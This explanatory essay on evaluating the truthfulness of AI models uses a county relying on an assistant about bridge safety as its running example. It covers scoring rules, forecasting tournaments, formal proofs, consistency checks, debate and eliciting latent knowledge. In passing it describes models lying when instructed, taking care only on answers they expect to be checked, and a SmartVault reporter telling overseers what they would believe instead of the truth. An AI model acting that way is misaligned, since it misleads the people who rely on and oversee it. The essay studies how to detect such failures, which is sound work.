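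MASK counts only false statements, so it would miss an assistant that doesn't mention a crack. Researchers disagree about whether a model that follows an instruction to mislead is deceiving anyone or just playing a part. Telling two small Llama 2 models to be honest and truthful improved their honesty scores by about 12% and 9%, so an assistant's results under the county's instructions may not hold under the contractor's.

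### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that imitation would produce errors even if every statement in the text were true.

Their proof relates writing true statements to recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random but plausible falsehoods. The language model can sort them by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write falsehoods at a rate of at least

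2 × (sorting error) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in a particular sense, and is usually small after this stage. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong ones. A model can't sort birthdays it hasn't learned, so it will make some up. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid this by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be a poor imitation of the text.

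Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering gives the higher expected score however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of scoring, and the tenth gives only partial credit for abstaining.

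Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions about bridges. One admits that it doesn't know the other 30, while the other guesses and gets six of them right. The usual scoring gives the honest assistant 70 points and the guesser 76, even though the guesser gave 24 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns more on average than abstaining when

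p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer costs three points. (The paper gives two, but its own formula gives three.) The honest assistant still gets 70 points, and the guesser gets 76 − 72 = 4.

Later training experiments suggest that this works if developers choose the rewards carefully. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But in *KARL* (2026), models trained with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one often learned to abstain from every question. Under these rewards, answering scores better than abstaining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Early in training, a model may be right less often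 than that on hard questions, so it scores better by abstaining. If it stops answering them, it won't learn to solve them.

### Forecasts

A model can do well on an old benchmark because the answers were in its training text. It can't have memorised the answer to a question about next month, and Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, gives this as a reason for testing models on future events. A common way to mark forecasts is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives event i a probability fᵢ, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over N events is

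B = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)².

A lower score is better. Suppose the assistant gives three bridges an 80%, 30% and 60% chance of closing this month, and only the first one closes. Its errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so its score is the average of their squares, (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.16. It would have scored 0.25 if it had said 50% every time.

This rule doesn't reward bluffing. If the assistant believes an event has probability p but states f, it should expect a score of

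p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when f equals p. An assistant that believes 60% and states 100% expects a score of 0.40 instead of 0.24. The Brier score also penalises forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative. The assistant in section one that gives every bridge a 70% chance of being sound, when 70% of them are, scores 0.21. One that could pick out the weak bridges with certainty would score 0.

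Metaculus has run a series of tournaments between AI forecasting systems, or bots, and professional human forecasters. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It combines the forecasts of the best ten bots and compares them with the professionals' combined forecasts, using its own scoring rule. The table gives results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

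| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish a tie. Metaculus makes this point about the spring result, which was based on 99 questions and was compatible with a true difference anywhere from −4.87 to 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

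On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. Entrants forecast things such as the price of crude oil, and the most points went to those who were closest to the outcome for longest. The people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and with hundreds of entrants, some of the final order will be due to luck.

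ForecastBench, another continuing test, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the Institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human benchmark has not changed in two years. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the Institute acknowledges that its adjustment grows less reliable with time and planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026.

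A system tested on future events can still copy current estimates. For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which reflects what many people think. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, and neither had the superforecasters' median. A good score on these questions may therefore show only that a system can recognise a good estimate it has been given.

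These tournaments also test whole systems, which may search the news and combine the answers of several models. In spring 2026, none of the bots that Metaculus itself runs with a standard prompt reached the top ten. An engineer who asks a model a question directly shouldn't expect it to match the winning system.

Waiting for answers delays results. A new system takes 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. Metaculus's spring tournament opened in January 2026 and its last questions resolved in May, but *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which analyzes the results, came out in September. By then, developers may have replaced the models that took part. The Cup covers about four months, so it can't test how well anyone forecasts whether a bridge will last thirty years.

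Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model about events that have already happened and withholding later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming that models outperform superforecasters used this method. If the outcome has leaked into the model's training data or search results, the test no longer measures forecasting.

### Formal proofs

In mathematics, an evaluator can sometimes establish that an answer is right without waiting and without trusting the model. Mathematicians write a statement and its proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable or deceptive.

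On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

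Their checks addressed several ways a checker might wrongly accept a proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They checked an exported copy that couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original files. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

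A kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a county wants a proof that every bridge on its list can carry forty tonnes, but a clerk loads an empty list. The statement is then true, because the list contains no bridge that can't carry forty tonnes, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, written before the certification, said experts would still have to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly.

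For the Riemann Hypothesis, this danger was small. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. He also announced a proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, but the verified theorems cover only the version for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, not the broader versions of the conjecture.

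A correct proof may also leave people without an explanation. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard said nobody yet fully understands this proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its million-dollar prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

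*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) calls mathematics an exceptional case because the test of success can coincide with what people want. That isn't possible for a bridge, because an engineer may prove that the design satisfies a formula for its load without knowing that the builder used cheaper steel.

### When the answer key is wrong

Outside formal mathematics, the answer key can be wrong. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong. A model that gets every question right will score 95%. A model that scores 98% must have reproduced some of the errors, perhaps because it memorised the key. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore indicate a less truthful model.

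Grading adds further errors. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use a language model to grade answers, and it may sometimes accept a wrong answer that is stated confidently. Automatic tests of code can also pass a bad answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a program that passes every test but has a bug on an untested input. Tests can also fail a good answer if they require a detail that was not in the question.

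In MASK, the automatic verdict disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of the examples checked. Some of these disagreements will cancel out, because the judge can miss lies as well as label other statements as lies. But o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had lying rates of 48.6% and 48.4%, and we can't tell from such a small difference which of them lies more.

Someone has to decide what happened before a forecast can be scored, and the answer can be unclear. If a county shuts one lane of a bridge, for example, people may disagree about whether the bridge has closed. When Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters, it leaves out questions that it has annulled or that had other problems with their resolution.

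An evaluator can look for errors in an answer key by rechecking questions where strong models agree with each other but disagree with the key. She should also recheck a random sample of the other questions. If she rechecks only the questions her favourite model was marked wrong on, its score can only rise.

### From checkable questions to the rest

The county can load-test a few bridges, but it will rely on the assistant for many more, and for questions that no load test can answer. It has to assume that success on the questions it can check extends to the others.

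Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show when an inference of this kind is sound. They describe what people want from a system as a large collection of requirements, each with its own examples, a measure of how badly the system does on them, and a limit on that measure. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern stop signs and another rare hazards. Because each requirement has its own limit, smooth driving on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian.

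The evaluator draws new requirements at random and measures how far the system exceeds each limit. She squares these excesses, averages them, and compares the result with the same average for requirements used in training. With scores and limits between 0 and 1, she can estimate the difference to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by drawing

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

new requirements and testing 1/ε examples of each, with the same amount of testing on the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 new requirements and ten examples of each. The result holds however the developers built the system.

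But she must draw the new requirements at random from everything the county cares about, and she can't score a requirement that nobody can check. The theorem therefore supports inferences only from some checkable requirements to others. To infer anything about the uncheckable ones, she needs a reason to think that the assistant handles them in the same way.

One reason would be a record of success on unfamiliar kinds of question. She could choose an assistant based on its answers about road bridges, then test it on railway bridges, using results she had set aside. If it is also accurate about railway bridges, and then about dams and tunnels, she has some evidence that it understands structures in general.

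Accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions doesn't always carry over to conditional ones, such as how closing the north bridge would affect the chance that the south one fails. If the north bridge stays open, nobody will learn the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year before it was published, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems have improved since, but the experts consulted for the article still thought them worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

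Training may also make a model more reliable on questions people can check than on ones they can't. Developers can reward correct answers where they have an answer key, but elsewhere they may have to rely on people's ratings, which reward answers that please the raters. A model trained both ways could be accurate about a bridge's load limits but merely persuasive about whether the bridge is "safe enough".

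A model might learn to recognise which answers someone will check, and take care only with those. To test for this, the county could load-test fifty bridges, keep the results secret, and ask the assistant about them as it would about any others. If the assistant does as well on these as on bridges with published results, the county has more reason to trust it about bridges that nobody has tested. Secret tests wouldn't help with a question such as how much risk is acceptable, because the county has no result to check the answer against.

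## Tests for cases where nobody knows the answer

Suppose the assistant gives a bridge an 80% chance of standing for another thirty years and a 70% chance of standing for another twenty. Nobody can check today how long the bridge will last. But a bridge that lasts thirty years has also lasted twenty, so the county can see that at least one of these figures is wrong without knowing anything about the bridge.

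A consistency check tests whether a model's answers can all be true together. Other methods that need no answer key compare a model's answers with those of other models, or have models argue in front of a judge.

### Answers that can't all be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general rule. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their correct answers, which nobody knows. The evaluator looks for a relation P between the questions that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers:

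P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

She then puts the questions to the model. If its answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong.

Their example is a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. Suppose it says 40%. Let w and s be the best estimates of the two chances that anyone could have made beforehand. Since w can't be larger than s,

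(0.5 − w) + (s − 0.4) = 0.1 + (s − w) ≥ 0.1,

so at least one of the model's figures is off by five percentage points or more. The check doesn't show which. If the best estimates were 30% and 40%, only the first figure is wrong, and if they were 50% and 70%, only the second is.

A pass proves much less. A model passes whether it assigns probabilities of 50% and 90% or 1% and 2%, although the two pairs can't both be right about Argentina.

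Fluri and colleagues tried the method on chess, where programs have long been better than any person who could check them. They used Leela Chess Zero, which rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, rotated and reflected each one, and recorded the largest change in Leela's rating. The change was more than 0.1 for 6.1% of the positions and more than 0.25 for 0.6%, or about 1,200 positions.

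In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but after that move it put the chance at zero. Searching eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that generated new positions from the worst ones found so far turned up as many as nine times more of the larger failures than random sampling did.

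The experiment tested an old version of one program, but it shows that a novice can find mistakes in the judgement of a player far stronger than any human. Leela's ratings of the other 99.4% of positions were roughly consistent, but such a high pass rate could be misleading because two matching ratings can both be wrong.

The researchers also put forecasting questions to two language models that OpenAI released in March 2023. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2:

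| Check | What it requires | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of, say, the 100-metre world record never get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chances of A, of B, of A given B and of B given A fit together | 68.6% | 58.8% |

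Models can give different answers to the same question by chance, but such variation explained less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies in the paraphrase test.

Consistency checks can also apply where people dispute whether a correct answer exists. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, they found 78 whom it refused but would have released if their criminal records had been worse. People disagree about who deserves bail, but hardly anyone thinks a worse record should improve a suspect's chances. The county could test its assistant's standard for "safe enough" the same way. If the assistant would close a bridge with a 1 in 10,000 risk of collapse but keep open an otherwise identical bridge with a 1 in 1,000 risk, its standard is incoherent, whatever level of risk the county would accept.

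### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate ones

A consistency check would be more useful if it showed, before the events happen, which of two forecasters to trust. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by comparing several forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores.

They measured inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell bets at its own odds, and gives Argentina the same 50% chance of winning and 40% chance of surviving the group stage as before. A trader sells it a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if Argentina wins, and buys one from it for 40 cents that pays $1 if Argentina survives the group stage. She is now 10 cents ahead, and she keeps at least that much whatever happens. If Argentina wins, the two payments cancel out. If it goes out in the group stage,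 neither ticket pays. If it survives but doesn't win, she gains another dollar.

The actual measure assumes a market in which prices move as people trade. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and gives its negation probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is zero when p + q = 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers took as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, which also add up to ten points away from 100%, it is more than five times as large, because an error matters more when the forecaster claims to be nearly certain.

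They applied ten checks to questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. One check concerns conditional forecasts. If the north bridge has a 50% chance of closing, and the south bridge has a 40% chance of closing if the north one does, then the chance that both close must be 20%. The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive figure means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

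| Measure | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "Either A or B" check | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge benchmark | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions, but the ten checks together did only slightly better than the ordinary benchmark. The correlations for the ten checks rose to 0.85 and 0.66 with a second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test. Part of these correlations arises because better models do better at everything, and the study compared only a few forecasters.

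OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons before answering, still failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the conditional ones on market questions. AI forecasters have improved greatly since then, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve by 2028, so that evaluators can compare newer forecasters without waiting for the outcomes.

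The correlation may disappear if developers aim for consistency directly. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to remove the trader's profit. It became more consistent on the checks they targeted, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An evaluator who uses consistency as a sign of accuracy therefore needs to know whether the developer trained for consistency.

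### False stories that hang together

The main objection to consistency checks, as to the coherence theory of truth, is that a false account of the world can be consistent. Paleka and colleagues mention a forecaster that answers 50% to everything and say it passes three of their checks, but it passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional check, because half of a half is a quarter, not a half, and it fails two others that involve similar reasoning. Adding more varied checks exposes this forecaster.

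But more checks won't expose every false account. Suppose an assistant takes all its beliefs about the county from a detailed novel in which the steel bridges are sound and the stone ones are crumbling. If it derives its forecasts from a single set of probabilities about that fictional county, it will pass all ten checks and any others that follow from the laws of probability, even if every real stone bridge is sound.

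Consistency checks are more powerful when at least a few of the questions have known answers. If each of ten bridges may be safe or unsafe, independently of the others, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent descriptions of them, and only one is entirely true. Logic alone can't eliminate any of the others, but a load test on one bridge eliminates half of the 1,024. The result also helps the county find mistakes in related claims. For example, if the test shows that a bridge can't carry forty tonnes, the county can identify the mistake when an assistant accepts that result but says the bridge can carry fifty.

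They also work better against some faults than others. Fluri and colleagues suggest using them to detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. A model that invents a reassuring answer for one caller may not invent the same one for the next, particularly if the evaluator asks in separate conversations. The assistant that believes the novel can easily stay consistent, because it says what it takes to be true. A capable liar might also stay consistent if it can work out the same false story each time.

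### Agreement within one model and between models

Kalai's birthday, in the previous section, suggests another test. The model gave three different dates, and an observer who didn't know the right one could still tell that it was guessing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns this into a score, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations. The evaluator asks the same question several times and groups the replies by meaning, so that two replies belong together if each implies the other. If a proportion p(c) of the replies falls in group c, the score is

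H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose the county asks the assistant ten times what is wrong with a bridge. If all ten replies mean that the third pier has cracked, their semantic entropy, H, is 0, even if the wording differs. If the assistant names the pier eight times and the deck twice, H is 0.50. If the replies are split equally among five faults, H is 1.61, and the assistant is probably guessing.

SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method described by Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, relies on the same idea, that accurate replies tend to agree while invented ones vary. Both methods miss a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly. The model that treats Lincoln as the first president would give that answer every time and score 0. A high score can also be a false alarm, since a prompt such as "Name a bridge built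 before 1900" has many correct answers.

An evaluator could ask other models too. In peer prediction, she scores a model by how much its answer helps someone predict what another model will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies this to language models. One model, the source, gives an answer, and another, the expert, uses it to predict the answer of a third, the target. We can write a simple version of the score as

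ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where both probabilities are the expert's. Suppose the target says that a bridge is weak, and the expert had given this a 50% chance. If the source's report of a cracked pier raises the chance to 80%, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A vague reply that leaves the expert at 50% earns nothing. A false assurance that lowers the chance to 20% costs the source 0.92.

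Agreeing with the majority isn't enough to earn points under this rule, because an answer that only repeats what the expert expected doesn't improve the prediction. If the source and the target have both studied the bridge, telling the truth about it is a good way for the source to improve the prediction. The paper reports that the method resists deception by strong models even when the supervision is weak.

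However, the score rewards any information that the models share, including their misconceptions. If both models have learned that fresh paint makes a bridge safe, the source's mention of the paint helps the expert predict the target's mistake.

Models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models on public benchmarks and finds that pairs of models agree substantially on questions both got wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of such questions. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Some of this may come from faulty answer keys, but the finding still weakens the case for treating the answers of several leading models as independent evidence.

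If 15 models each answered 80% of questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Their mistakes were not independent, since models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model scored 90.5%, but nobody could have known which model to follow without the answer key.

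### Labels that predict one another

A developer may want to train a model to recognise true statements about matters that people can't judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have the model produce its own training labels, using a method called internal coherence maximisation. Given a set of statements, it searches for the labels "true" and "false" that fit together best, by maximising

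U = α · Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − (number of contradictions).

Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, P is the model's own probability, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can guess each label from the others. Giving every statement the same label would also make the labels easy to guess, and the second part penalises this when some statements contradict each other.

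The paper illustrates the rule with two pairs of opposite statements. In the first pair, one statement is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on a software test with writing correct code in the same way. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, so only four of the sixteen possible labellings are consistent. The most predictable of these, given the model's existing idea of harmlessness, counts honesty and correct code as more harmless. The opposite labelling is equally consistent, so logic alone couldn't have chosen between them.

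Checking every possible labelling of thousands of statements would take too long, so the program starts with a small random set of labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise U and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, so that it can recover from a bad start.

The researchers then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on correct ones. Accuracy at judging solutions to mathematics problems was 77.0% with the model's own labels and 78.1% with the correct ones. On a test of common misconceptions, it was 90.9% and 92.0%. The most relevant result for unanswerable questions is on a task people find hard, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, but the model reached 79.7% without using any of their labels. Training on the correct labels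 gave 80.5%.

To show where the method fails, Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as the better poem in each pair. The model did no better than chance, because this preference was not part of its concept of a good poem. The method finds a concept already prominent in the model, which may not be the one the evaluator has in mind. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that methods of this kind succeed when the model produced by training on text already approximates the source of the true data well.

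Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for cases where something else is more prominent than truth. In place of Wen's method, they used one that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate, along with several that read the model's activations. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When they asked for the factual accuracy of politicians' and commentators' claims, nearly all the methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

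The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, they were about as confident in labelling the opinions true or false as in labelling the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues discovered these failures because they had the correct labels. A county that used such a method to sort claims about untested bridges would get consistent labels, but it might not find out that they recorded what most engineers believe rather than what is true.

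### Why true examples may not be enough

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a program could learn to detect a model's falsehoods from true statements alone. In their setting, a model hallucinates if it would make even one false statement. The detector receives all the true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats, and can check whether the model would make any given statement. It succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

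An example with bridges shows why this can be impossible. Suppose the county has an endless list of numbered bridges, and either all of them are safe or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model says that every bridge is safe. The detector sees only statements such as "bridge 1 is safe", and an adversary chooses their order.

The adversary repeats "bridge 1 is safe" until the detector reports that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually report this, because bridge 1 might be the only safe one. The adversary then repeats "bridge 2 is safe" until the detector reports hallucination again, which it must do because bridges 1 and 2 might be the only safe ones. The adversary does the same for every other bridge on the infinite list. Every bridge is therefore safe and the model was right, but the detector has wrongly reported hallucination infinitely many times.

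Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out K from true examples. A learner can't do this for most collections of possible truths. Their illustration seems to be mistaken, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. In the illustration, the statements are whole numbers and K is the set of all multiples of some unknown number, and they say that no detector exists. But a detector could take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, which will eventually be the unknown number.

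The problem becomes easy if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. It flags the model as soon as it receives a labelled falsehood that the model would assert. Any falsehood the model asserts will eventually appear in the list, and the detector never flags a model that asserts none.

In ordinary language, we can also get a labelled falsehood from a true statement: if we learn that bridge 7 is weak, we know that "bridge 7 is safe" is false. The impossibility proof relies on sets of true statements that never rule anything out in this way. If the denial of every false statement eventually appeared among the true examples, and the detector knew which statements contradict each other, it would need only true examples. But for the questions in this section, nobody can supply labelled falsehoods or their denials.

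### The diamond in the vault

A model may know the answer even when no person does. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. The Alignment Research Center set out the problem in 2021 with a story about a diamond.

An AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. It operates the doors and other machinery, and it contains a predictor that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. The owners judge the system by the video. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks normal. A good enough predictor would still represent the theft internally, because the theft affects what happens later.

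The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. They hope for a reporter that says what the predictor takes to be true, but they might get one that works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that instead:

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Reporter of what is true | Reporter of what people believe |
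|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It has gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and covers the camera with a picture | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The owners can label the first two cases correctly, and the reporters agree on them. The owners would label the third case incorrectly because they too would misread the picture. Suppose 100 of their 10,000 training cases contain a hidden theft. The truthful reporter contradicts those 100 labels while the other contradicts none, so training favours the wrong reporter. If the owners discard every doubtful case and happen to keep only correct labels, the two reporters do equally well, so training favours neither.

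The owners can't count on training to find the truthful reporter by favoring simplicity, because the truthful reporter may not be simpler than its rival. It has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, while its rival needs a model of how people interpret videos. As the predictor's picture of the world grows stranger, the translation may get harder while people stay much the same. Consistency checks don't help much either, because someone fooled by a picture of a diamond has coherent beliefs, and so does a reporter that imitates them.

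Better instruments help. The owners could install a second camera, keep its recordings out of the training labels, and later compare them with the reporter's answers. If the reporter answers "Yes" when only the second camera shows an empty stand, the owners learn that it reports what people would believe from the first camera. But if a thief fools both cameras, the comparison can't show which kind of reporter they have. This problem remains even though the reporter has access to everything inside the predictor. Outside observers are in a worse position because they have only the assistant's statements about a bridge, and an assistant that says what engineers would believe will satisfy every engineer who checks it.

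### Debate before a judge who knows less

A judge who can't assess an answer may still be able to assess an argument about it. In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors, such as a crack in a bridge that the other claims is sound. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

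To test the idea, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. One solution is to ask the judge about a long story that only the debaters can read. The debaters quote passages to support their answers. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews these experiments. Very short debates in 2022 did not improve judges' accuracy. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the advantage shrank when they could read the story themselves. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge, rather than from helping the judge evaluate evidence already in view.

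More recent studies have used judges who lack expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o with reference sources argue for three rounds about whether a claim is true. Human judges record their opinion and their confidence before and after the debate, which shows whose views it changed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Across all their experiments, 507 people each made one judgement.

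Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single consultant it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement from debate is real but less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best result, 65.3%.

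Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, another criticised the answer, and a weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. For the other two pairs it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising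 them. A single criticism provided almost all of the benefit, and further argument added nothing measurable.

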